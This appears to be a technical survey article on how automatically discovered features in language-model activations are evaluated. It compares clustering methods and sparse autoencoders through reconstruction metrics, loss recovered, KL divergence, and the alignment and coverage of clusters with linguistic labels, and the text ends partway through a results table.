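# Evaluation metrics for automatically discovered features in language-model activations

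## How features are found in activations, and why scoring them is hard

Unsupervised feature discovery is the search for meaningful structure inside a language model without a prior list of what to look for. It is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers record the vectors that a model computes as it processes text, then run a clustering or decomposition algorithm on them to get between a few dozen and several million candidate features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single property of the text, such as the token being a verb, the passage being in French, or the sentence mentioning a bridge. Evaluation metrics measure how close a set of features comes to that ideal, which is difficult because nobody knows what the right set of features is.

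### Activations and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. Most feature discovery uses activations from the residual stream of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

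The individual entries of an activation have no special status, because if the whole space were rotated and the model's weight matrices were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Checking each entry in search of a "French" one is therefore unpromising. Researchers usually work from the linear representation hypothesis, which assumes that a feature is a direction in the space, which may point anywhere, and that an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present.

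A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Superposition is the idea that models use this to represent more features than they have dimensions. Three features can share a two-dimensional plane, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, a readout along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, and a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes the error. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

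Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed this in small trained networks that had to fit five features of varying importance into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more than two despite the resulting interference.

There is a decent case that large models do something similar. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that a model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, even if the next layer can only read them linearly. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and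 colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in language models as a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which can also happen when there are no more features than neurons. The survey treats the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists several counterexamples.

### Clustering

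Clustering groups activations that lie close together and treats each group as a candidate feature. In k-means, the best-known method, the researcher picks the number of clusters, K, and places K starting points. The algorithm assigns every activation to its nearest point, moves each point to the mean of its activations, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The final points are called centroids. No step increases the total squared distance between activations and their assigned points, but the final clusters can depend on the starting points.

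The LessWrong post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* clusters activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The author subtracted the mean from each activation, scaled the result to length one, and ran k-means with K = 64 on a sample of a million. The author then split every cluster in two, five times over, which gave 2,048 clusters. One of the first 64 held nouns, and its first split separated physical things from social and abstract ones. The verb cluster split less cleanly, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides.

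Agglomerative hierarchical clustering builds such a tree from the bottom up. Every item starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. With average linkage, the distance between two groups is the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each. The merges form a tree called a dendrogram, which the researcher cuts to get clusters. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) stops merging at a fixed distance of 0.5, while *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) cuts the tree dynamically, with settings that favour many small clusters.

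Hierarchical clustering of activations predates modern language models. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman applied it to a small recurrent network he had trained to predict the next word, and nouns and verbs formed separate branches. The method takes a lot of computation on large datasets, since a million activations have about 500 billion pairwise distances.

Leader clustering avoids that problem by going through the activations once, in a stream. The first activation becomes an exemplar. Each later one joins the group of its nearest exemplar if that exemplar is within a set distance, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. The distance threshold and the data determine K, so the researcher does not choose it.

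In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) sets the threshold as a percentile of the distances between activations in a calibration sample. On one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B-it, the 8th percentile gave 226 groups and the 0.5th percentile gave 18,674. Rumbelow keeps the exemplars fixed because running averages drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the stream. But the result then depends on the order of the stream, since whichever activation arrives first becomes the exemplar.

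As researchers usually apply them, all of these methods put each activation in exactly one group. A French legal text about a bridge can go with the French texts, the legal texts or the texts about bridges, or get its own cluster if K is large enough.

### Sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning starts from the picture that superposition suggests. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, suppose that each activation x is a sum of a few unknown feature vectors, drawn from a much larger stock, and try to learn the stock from the activations alone. Their tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer. In its standard form it computes

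z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder, E and b, turns the activation into a code z with one entry per feature. Most entries are zero. The decoder, D and c, multiplies each feature's direction (a column of D) by its entry in the code and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts all four to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the code's entries, which pushes the network towards using few features. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The directions have a fixed length of one because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to match.

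The resulting dictionary is described by its width and its L0. Width is the number of features in the dictionary, often a multiple of the activation's dimension. For example, a ratio of 2 gives 1,024 features for activations with 512 entries. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used up to 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. L0 is the average number of features active on one activation. It changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient for training. The penalty in the formula is used in its place, but it also pulls the strength of every active feature towards zero.

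Much of the later design work tries to control sparsity without this side effect. The table lists the main variants, most of which *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) trained and compared. The last row comes from the overview in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025).

| Variant | Change from the standard design |
|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the k largest entries of the code and zeroes the rest, which sets L0 directly and makes the penalty unnecessary |
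| BatchTopK | Applies the same rule across a batch, so the number of active features can vary between activations |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature and zeroes any value below it |
| Gated | Separates the decision whether a feature is active from the estimate of its strength |
| P-anneal | Moves the penalty closer to a plain count of active features as training goes on |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested dictionaries together, so that the smaller ones must also reconstruct the activation alone |
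| KL-divergence loss | Replaces reconstruction error with the change in the model's output probabilities |

### K-means as a dictionary with one active feature

K-means clustering is a special case of dictionary learning in which each activation has exactly one active feature (L0 equals 1) and that feature's strength is fixed at 1. The reconstruction is then a single dictionary entry, so the best choice for each activation is the nearest entry, and the best place for each entry is the mean of the activations that use it. This equivalence is well known in signal processing, where *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* (2015) uses it to analyse a dictionary algorithm in a simple case.

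If an entry's strength can vary, the entries are directions rather than points, and each activation goes to the direction that gives the largest response, as *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) describes. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) takes an intermediate approach to sorting the sentences in a model's written reasoning. It trains a TopK autoencoder with a deliberately small dictionary and a low k, and treats it as a clustering method.

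K is therefore the natural counterpart of dictionary width, since both count the entries in a dictionary, but equal counts don't give equal expressive power. With 64 clusters there are 64 possible reconstructions, while 64 features with two active at a time give 2,016 possible pairs, each with adjustable strengths. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) treats the size of a dictionary and the number of entries needed to describe one input as separate quantities that can be traded against each other. For example, someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could save a word by coining "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

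The nominal width of an SAE can also overstate how many features it uses. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier dictionary of 34 million features in which only 12 million ever became active on a large sample of text; the rest were dead. The comparison fails completely at unlimited width, because a dictionary with an L0 of 1 could then reconstruct everything perfectly by having an entry for every possible activation. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both point out that such a dictionary would explain nothing.

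### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

If someone does have labels for a property, they can check whether a feature tracks it. For example, suppose four of ten tokens belong to a date. The feature has strengths 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 on the four date tokens, and 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on the other six. If the feature counts as active whenever its strength is above zero, it is active on five tokens, three of them in dates.

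Precision is the share of tokens on which the feature is active that have the property, here 3 of 5, or 0.6. Recall is the share of tokens with the property on which the feature is active, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.67 here and is high only if both are high. With a stricter cut-off of 0.6, the feature is active on two tokens, both in dates. Precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 0.5, but F1 is again 0.67. So a feature that is active on too many tokens can have the same F1 as one that is active on too few.

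AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen token with the property has a higher strength than a randomly chosen token without it, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The date token has the higher strength in 17 and ties in 4, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

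AUROC ignores how rare the property is, so it can make a feature look better than it is. If there were a hundred times as many non-date tokens, with the same distribution of activation strengths, the AUROC would stay at 0.79, but precision at the original cut-off would drop from 0.6 to under 0.02.

### No list of true features

Peng and colleagues count a true feature as recovered if one of the dictionary's directions is nearly the same as the true feature's, or if one of the dictionary's features is active on nearly the same inputs, with F1 above a chosen level. These criteria would largely settle how to score a dictionary if the true features were known, but in a real language model neither the features nor their number is known. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues had to invent synthetic features for their toy networks. They found it hard even to define the word "feature" to their satisfaction.

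Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. They measure how closely the features reconstruct the activation, and how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original. They match features against lists of labelled concepts, such as parts of speech, or against the positions of pieces in a board game, where the labels are exact. They test whether a single feature, or a simple classifier that uses a few features, can detect a given property. They ask another language model whether the texts that activate a feature have anything in common. They also test the measures themselves on random or synthetic data, where the right score is known or at least easier to guess.

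Each of these depends on its own assumption. Gao and colleagues concede that their test against labelled properties relies heavily on a view of which features are natural. This is a particular problem for anyone looking for something new. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts the researcher could not have specified beforehand. A list of labels written in advance will tend to omit such concepts, so a test based on it can give a real discovery and a meaningless feature the same score.

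## Reconstruction accuracy

The most common way to score a set of features is to rebuild each activation from its active features and measure how much is missing. Researchers either compare the rebuilt vector with the original or substitute it for the original in the model and see how the model's predictions change.

### Squared error and explained variance

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂. For N activations,

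MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖x − x̂‖²

Some authors also divide by the number of entries in the activation, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

For example, suppose a toy model has the four activations (7, 1), (7, −1), (1, 2) and (1, −2). K-means with K = 2 puts the first two in a cluster with centroid (7, 0) and the last two in a cluster with centroid (1, 0). The squared errors are 1, 1, 4 and 4, so the MSE is 2.5.

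Whether 2.5 is good depends on how spread out the activations are. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) therefore compares the error with that of a trivial method, which always predicts the mean activation μ:

FVU = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − μ‖²

explained variance = 1 − FVU

In the example, μ is (4, 0), and the squared distances from it are 10, 10, 13 and 13, which average 11.5. The FVU is 2.5/11.5, or about 0.22, so the clusters explain about 78 percent of the variance.

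Small changes to the formula can change the result a lot. Forgetting to subtract the mean makes the denominator the average squared length of the activations, 27.5, and gives an explained variance of 91 percent for the same two clusters. Another version computes the ratio for each activation and averages the ratios, which gives more weight to activations near the mean and results in 80 percent here.

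Explained variance also doesn't depend on which parts of an activation the model uses. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large collection of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, makes this point about FVU. In the toy example, the centroids reproduce the first entry of every activation perfectly and lose the second entirely. If the later layers read only the second entry, the clusters would explain 78 percent of the variance but preserve none of the information those layers use.

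### Loss recovered and KL divergence

To test whether a reconstruction keeps the information the model uses, researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation. They usually measure how much worse the predictions get using cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower loss is better. The simplest measure is the increase in loss, which *Gemma Scope* uses as its main one.

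Loss recovered puts that increase on a scale. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a definition equivalent to

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rec) / (L_zero − L_orig)

L_orig is the loss of the unmodified model, L_rec is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is the loss after zero ablation, which replaces the activation with a vector of zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that gives the same loss as zero ablation scores 0. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the score can be negative if the reconstruction gives a higher loss than zero ablation.

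Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the reconstruction raises it to 3.3, and zero ablation raises it to 12.0. Loss recovered is then 8.7/9.0, or 97 percent. Even with this score, the loss increase of 0.3 means that the model typically gives the correct token only about 74 percent of its original probability.

The score looks high because its zero point is the loss after deleting the whole residual stream at a layer. That deletion ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction is a huge improvement. Gao and colleagues report that their SAE with 16 million features recovered 98.2 percent of GPT-4's loss by this measure. But the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, a comparison they consider more natural.

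*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that the zero point also distorts comparisons between different parts of a model. Zeroing the output of a single attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens) does much less harm than zeroing the residual stream, because the rest of the stream remains. If zeroing the layer's output raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.1, and an SAE trained on that output gives 3.02, the SAE recovers 80 percent of the loss. It looks worse than the residual-stream SAE at 97 percent, although it raises the loss by only 0.02, compared with 0.3. The paper recommends recording the raw losses as well, and notes that some researchers would prefer a milder zero point, such as replacing the activation with its mean. If that raised the loss to 7.0 in the residual-stream example, the score would drop from 97 to about 93 percent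 with no change to the SAE.

Loss recovered now barely distinguishes between good methods. *C²R* (2026) tests a new training penalty on several SAE designs. All of them except the Matryoshka SAEs recovered all of the original loss at the sparsity levels tested.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is stricter. It compares the model's full set of predictions before and after the substitution:

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

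Here pᵢ is the probability the original model gives to token i being next, qᵢ is the probability after the substitution, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers average it over many positions in a text.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Substituting the reconstructed activations changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.3) + 0, or about 0.027. If the text continues with the second token, the cross-entropy loss at that position falls from 1.61 to 1.20, an apparent improvement. Over a long text, decreases like this can cancel out increases elsewhere, so a reconstruction can recover 100 percent of the loss while altering many individual predictions. Changes in opposite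 directions cannot cancel in the KL divergence, so it is the better test of whether the features preserve the original model's behavior.

MSE often tracks the KL divergence and the increase in loss. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only dictionary width, MSE had a clean power-law relationship with both. The relationship could break when they changed the number of active features after training. MSE is therefore a reasonable substitute for the other two when comparing similar dictionaries, but a riskier one otherwise.

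### Why accuracy is read against L0

None of these figures means much without L0, because accurate reconstruction is only impressive if few features are active at a time. Any 512 directions at right angles to each other can reproduce a 512-entry activation exactly if all of them can be active at once. Karvonen and colleagues include a baseline that does this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. With every component in use, the reconstruction is perfect and L0 is about equal to the dimension of the activation. The raw entries of the activation, or any rotation of them, would do just as well.

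Researchers therefore plot accuracy against L0. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced the JumpReLU design, describes the usual procedure. For each design, researchers fix the dictionary width and train a series of SAEs with different sparsity settings (λ, or k in a TopK SAE). They then plot each SAE's L0 and accuracy as a point on the design's curve. A design is better if it is more accurate at the same L0. On activations from Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs matched or beat TopK and Gated SAEs across the range of L0 values.

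Comparing SAE designs by a single point on each one's curve of accuracy against sparsity can easily mislead. An SAE that explains 92 percent of the variance with 100 active features may be better or worse than one that explains 88 percent with 30, and judging between them requires the rest of both curves. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs with L0 values spread between 20 and 200. In their tests on Gemma-2-2B, the designs differed clearly in accuracy below an L0 of 100, with BatchTopK the most accurate and the standard ReLU design the least. Between 100 and 500, most scored about the same.

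The dictionaries being compared must also have the same width, because a larger dictionary fits the activations more closely at the same L0. Gao and colleagues call comparisons of MSE across widths unfair for this reason.

It is also unclear whether 100 percent is the right target. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results contains a term that does not shrink as the dictionary grows. With 32 active features, the formula gives a normalised error of about 0.20 even for the widest dictionaries. It can't hold at unlimited width, but at realistic sizes part of the activations seems hard to describe sparsely. One possibility they raise is that this part is unstructured noise, which a good set of features ought to leave out.

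### K-means compared with sparse autoencoders

K-means has an L0 of 1, which puts it at the far left of the trade-off plot, and it is a useful test of what SAE scores mean. SAEs explain most of the variance in activations. This may be because activations are sums of sparse features, or because they fall into clusters that SAEs exploit. If the clusters are the reason, k-means should score well too.

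In a weekend experiment, Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research (StefanHex on LessWrong) compared k-means clustering with public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small open model with 512-dimensional activations. Heimersheim used 4,096 and 16,384 clusters to roughly match the widths of the SAEs. The clusters explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance, which was comparable to standard SAEs, but the better SAE designs often exceeded 90 percent.

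An earlier version of the post made stronger claims for clustering, reporting that it explained up to 90 percent of the variance and that only SAEs with an L0 above 100 could match it. Other researchers then helped to find two problems, one of which was that Heimersheim's code did not subtract the mean. The table shows how the correction changed the k-means figures for a sample of a million activations.

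| Layer | Clusters | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 16,384 | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 80.4% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 16,384 | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Heimersheim regarded this as the minor problem. The major one was that the comparison mixed two versions of explained variance. The SAE figures came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE results, and used the version that averages a separate ratio for each activation, while the k-means figures used the conventional version. Heimersheim found the two versions roughly proportional, with a factor that differed by layer, so either can rank a set of methods if it is used for all of them. With the conventional version used throughout, the apparent advantage of clustering disappeared.

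Heimersheim also tried a hybrid that keeps some principal components and clusters what remains. At layer 4, with 4,096 dictionary entries in total, explained variance rose from 72 percent with no principal components to 82 percent with 50, 91 percent with 200 and 99.96 percent with 500. The hybrid did roughly as well as standard SAEs.

Heimersheim gave several reasons for caution:

- The experiment did not get the checking that a full paper would.
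- The SAEs may have been weak, with dictionaries only 8 and 32 times the dimension of the activations.
- Sixteen thousand clusters may fill a space well enough to explain most of the variance in almost anything. A quick run on random data, with code that Heimersheim had not checked, gave 70 to 85 percent.
- SAEs might have a larger lead on the model's prediction loss, which the experiment did not measure.

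Heimersheim concluded that the result is evidence neither for nor against SAEs. That seems right for SAEs in general, but the experiment does weaken one argument for them. If one active cluster can explain 87 percent of the variance, the fact that an SAE explains 90 percent does not show that activations are sums of sparse features.

### Regions with their own directions

A centroid carries no information about how the members of its cluster differ from each other. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, add that information with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It divides the activation space into K regions. Each region has a centroid μₖ and a few directions of its own, the columns of a matrix Wₖ, which capture the main ways in which activations vary within it. The reconstruction is essentially

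x̂ = μₖ + Wₖz

where z holds the activation's position along each of the region's directions. In the toy example from earlier, a single vertical direction per cluster would bring the error down to zero.

Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the MSE of these MFAs, of k-means with the same numbers of clusters, and of one public SAE per layer on 10 million activations from Wikipedia text. They divided each MSE by the number of entries in the activation.

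| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 | K-means, 1,000 | K-means, 8,000 | K-means, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.530 | 1.265 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 7.629 | 6.622 | 5.966 |
| Llama, 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Llama, 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.066 |

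At the same K, the k-means error is 1.3 to 1.5 times the MFA error. An MFA stores eleven vectors per region, so this comparison favours it. But even the smallest MFA, with about 11,000 vectors, matches or beats k-means with 32,000 clusters on all four layers. Adding local directions evidently reduces the error more efficiently than adding clusters. Each doubling of K reduces the k-means error by only about 5 to 7 percent, excluding layer 8 of Llama, where the figures have too few digits to measure the change.

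The SAEs beat the other methods on layer 6 of Gemma and layer 22 of Llama. Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs do best in every setting, but in their table the largest MFA beats the SAE on layer 18 of Gemma, and every MFA and k-means run has less than a third of the SAE's error on layer 8 of Llama. A thousand centroids are unlikely to describe a layer that much better than a working SAE, so the layer 8 result may reflect a problem with that SAE or with the scaling of its inputs.

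The table doesn't show which method is best overall, because it omits L0 for the SAEs and the dictionaries differ in size. The errors are also not normalised, so they can't be compared across rows.

A small experiment in *SplInterp* (2025) helps explain the general pattern. The paper trained TopK SAEs on 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. Their error was always lower than that of k-means, but higher than that of k-means with one principal component added to each cluster. This agreed with the paper's theory that SAEs are less accurate than fitting the best directions in each region separately. The MFAs resemble that more accurate method, yet they reconstruct activations less accurately than the SAEs on two of the four real layers. Shafran and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's flexibility to combine different features for every activation, whereas the MFA is limited to ten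 directions once it has picked a region.

Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label a sample of regions as narrow or broad, based on 25 typical contexts for each. Narrow regions centre on a specific token, such as "in" or "National", and broad ones cover a theme, such as films or emotions. Three people also labelled 29 of the regions, and all the labels agreed. In both models, the share of narrow regions grew as K increased and error fell. The shift was large in Gemma, but most regions in Llama were still broad at K = 32,000. The same K can therefore produce mostly narrow regions in one model and mostly broad ones in another.

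A broad concept often spans several regions. Of 670 regions in the MFAs with K = 8,000, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 percent with all three. Shafran and colleagues also tested steering, pushing the model's activations towards a centroid to make it write about the matching concept. Steering did not improve consistently as K grew, even though the reconstruction error kept falling. They suggest that extra regions may mainly split broad concepts into parts.

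### Accurate reconstructions and meaningful parts

High explained variance means that the reconstruction loses little of the activation, and low KL divergence means that it loses little of the information the model uses for its predictions. Neither metric measures whether the individual features are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe the trade-off curve as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

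Shafran and colleagues tried to measure the gap directly by breaking down 50 activations with each method and calculating how much of each reconstruction came from parts that make sense in context, weighting each part by its length. The average was 96 percent for the MFA and 29 percent for the SAEs, but the two methods were tested differently. An SAE feature passed if a language model judged that its published description related to the text. The local part of an MFA reconstruction passed if student annotators saw a concept that the activation shared with its nearest neighbours in the region and not with the farthest points. An MFA reconstruction also has only two parts, while an SAE's can have dozens. The SAEs probably contain many features that are hard to interpret in context, but these averages are not a reliable measure of the gap's size.

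Cunningham and Conerly (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, recall that colleagues at Anthropic replaced the usual sparsity penalty with one based on the tanh function, which flattens out for large values. This improved the trade-off between L0 and MSE but made the features significantly harder to interpret, and the team abandoned the idea. Cunningham and Conerly later suspected that the team had judged the penalty too harshly, at least for wide and very sparse dictionaries. Gated and TopK SAEs had also produced features that were active unusually often, which turned out to be acceptable at low L0.

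In an experiment by Cunningham and Conerly, Gated and TopK SAEs were much better than standard ones on L0 and MSE, but not visibly more interpretable. Cunningham and Conerly scored 100 features by hand, without knowing which SAE each came from, on how consistent and how complex their activation patterns were, and found no discernible difference between the designs.

One proposed explanation is that the newer designs mostly correct how strongly features activate. Under the standard penalty, a feature that should have an activation of 10 might come out at 9. Correcting this reduces the reconstruction error even if every direction in the dictionary stays the same.

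## Coverage and alignment: matching clusters to labelled linguistic concepts

Comparing features with categories people have defined, such as parts of speech, word endings or types of meaning, is a more direct test of whether the features are meaningful. Alignment is the share of discovered clusters that match one of these categories, and coverage is the share of the categories that have a matching cluster.

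Both measures come from research on BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words rather than write text, and on similar models. These models are much smaller than current ones, and much of the work on feature discovery now uses sparse autoencoders, but the measures still work for any method that sorts words into groups.

### When a cluster matches a label

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) ran 250,000 sentences from news articles through BERT and recorded each word's activation at every layer. They kept about 210,000 word occurrences, leaving out function words and words that appeared only once or more than ten times. They then used agglomerative clustering to sort each layer's activations into 1,000 clusters. At each step, the algorithm merged the two clusters whose merger would least increase the total squared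 distance between activations and their cluster centroids (Ward's criterion).

They also labelled every word. Some labels came from spelling or from existing word lists. For others, such as parts of speech, the researchers trained taggers, which are models that assign a label to each word in a sentence. They then checked each cluster against each label:

1. Count the words in the cluster that carry the label.
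2. Divide by the total number of words in the cluster.
3. If the result is at least some threshold θ, the cluster is aligned with the label.

Dalvi and colleagues set θ to 90 percent, as did Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, which applied the method to seven models. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) raised it to 95 percent. A cluster of 200 words that includes 184 plural nouns (92 percent) passes at 90 percent but fails at 95. Labelling errors can take up part of the 5 or 10 percent of mismatches that θ allows. The taggers that Sajjad and colleagues trained were about 95 to 97 percent accurate, so a cluster made up entirely of plural nouns could appear to be only 96 percent pure.

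The matching rule tests precision and ignores recall. The 184 plural nouns could be a small fraction of all the plural nouns in the data, and the cluster would still match. (The formula that Sajjad and colleagues print divides by the number of words with the label, which would require one cluster to hold 90 percent of all plural nouns. But their own example divides by the size of the cluster, as the other papers do.)

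Dalvi and colleagues found that 30 percent of the clusters in BERT's last layer matched a part of speech and 23 percent matched a pattern of capitalisation. About 10 percent matched a semantic tag, such as "month of the year", and only 0.5 percent matched a word ending. Clusters based on shared strings of letters were more common in the lower layers.

These percentages depend heavily on how fine-grained the labels are. The standard list of parts of speech separates singular from plural nouns and past-tense from present-tense verbs. When Dalvi and colleagues merged these labels into nine broad categories, the share of matching clusters rose from 30 to 50 percent, although the clusters had not changed. Sajjad and colleagues merged the labels into 27 categories, and the share of matching BERT clusters rose from 13 to 42 percent.

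Adding more kinds of label also raises alignment. Using every kind of label they tried, Sajjad and colleagues found that alignment ranged from 43.6 percent in XLNet, an English model, to 72.4 percent in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual one. They suggest that training on several languages leads a model to learn more linguistic properties. But many of XLM-RoBERTa's matches are with labels that are only strings of letters. They attribute these matches to the way the model cuts words into many short pieces, which produces clusters of words that share a few letters. A model with higher alignment also isn't necessarily better, since XLNet outperforms BERT on a standard set of language tasks but has lower alignment.

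Alignment does change when a model changes in a known way. In BERT, at most 23 percent of a layer's clusters matched a part of speech. When Durrani and colleagues trained BERT further to label parts of speech, the figure rose to about 84 percent. It dropped below 5 percent in the final layers when they instead trained BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, a task that depends much less on grammar.

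### Alignment and coverage

Alignment alone gives full marks to a method that finds a thousand clusters of nouns and nothing else. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, therefore added coverage. Let C be the set of words in a cluster, and L the set of words with a given label. Each word counts once for every time it occurs. The cluster and the label match if

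|C ∩ L| / |C| ≥ θ

where |C| is the number of words in the cluster and |C ∩ L| is the number of those that carry the label. For K clusters and M labels,

alignment = (number of clusters that match at least one label) / K

coverage = (number of labels that match at least one cluster) / M

score = ½ × alignment + ½ × coverage

Hawasly and colleagues use a threshold of 95 percent and consider only clusters with more than five different words.

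For example, suppose there are 20 clusters and five labels: noun, verb, adjective, adverb and pronoun. One method finds 18 clusters of nouns (animals, cities, tools and so on) and two mixed clusters. Its alignment is 18/20, or 90 percent, but its coverage is only 1/5, or 20 percent. Another method finds one pure cluster for each label and 15 mixed ones. Its alignment is 25 percent and its coverage is 100 percent. The combined scores, 0.55 and 0.63, don't show that the first method misses four of the five labels while the second produces mostly mixed clusters.

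Coverage uses the same fraction as alignment, so it also ignores recall. One small cluster of adverbs is enough to cover "adverb", even if the other clusters mix thousands of adverbs with other kinds of words. If each word has one label, a cluster can match only one label at a threshold of 95 percent, so K clusters can cover at most K labels.

The word "coverage" has several other meanings in this field. In one table, Sajjad and colleagues use it for the share of clusters that match a label, which Hawasly and colleagues call alignment. In work on board-game models, it is the average, over all labelled properties, of the best F1 that any feature achieves. It can also mean the share of a dictionary's features that a dataset activates. This last measure uses no labels, so a high value does not show that any feature matches a known concept.

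### Comparing clustering methods

Hawasly and colleagues wanted a less memory-intensive alternative to agglomerative clustering, which needs about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 BERT activations. They compared agglomerative clustering with k-means and a version of leader clustering. The latter condenses nearby activations into between 220,000 and 250,000 centroids in a single pass over the data, then uses agglomerative clustering to group the centroids.

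To have something close to a right answer, the paper uses BERT models fine-tuned on three labelling tasks, because fine-tuning makes the upper layers organise words by the labels. The paper lists 48 labels for parts of speech, 73 for semantic tags and 1,272 for combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). CCG labels describe how a word combines with its neighbours. In the phrase "in the US", for example, the label for "in" marks a word that takes a noun phrase on its right and forms a prepositional phrase.

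The table shows their results for the last layer, with K = 600. The samples contain 222,000 to 245,000 words, about as many as agglomerative clustering could process in 500 gigabytes of memory. The full datasets contain roughly 800,000 to 920,000 words.

| Labels | Method | Data | Alignment | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Agglomerative | Sample | 47.8% | 60.0% | 0.54 |
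| Parts of speech | K-means | Sample | 60.2% | 60.0% | 0.60 |
| Parts of speech | Leader | Full | 62.0% | 71.1% | 0.67 |
| Parts of speech | K-means | Full | 68.3% | 75.5% | 0.72 |
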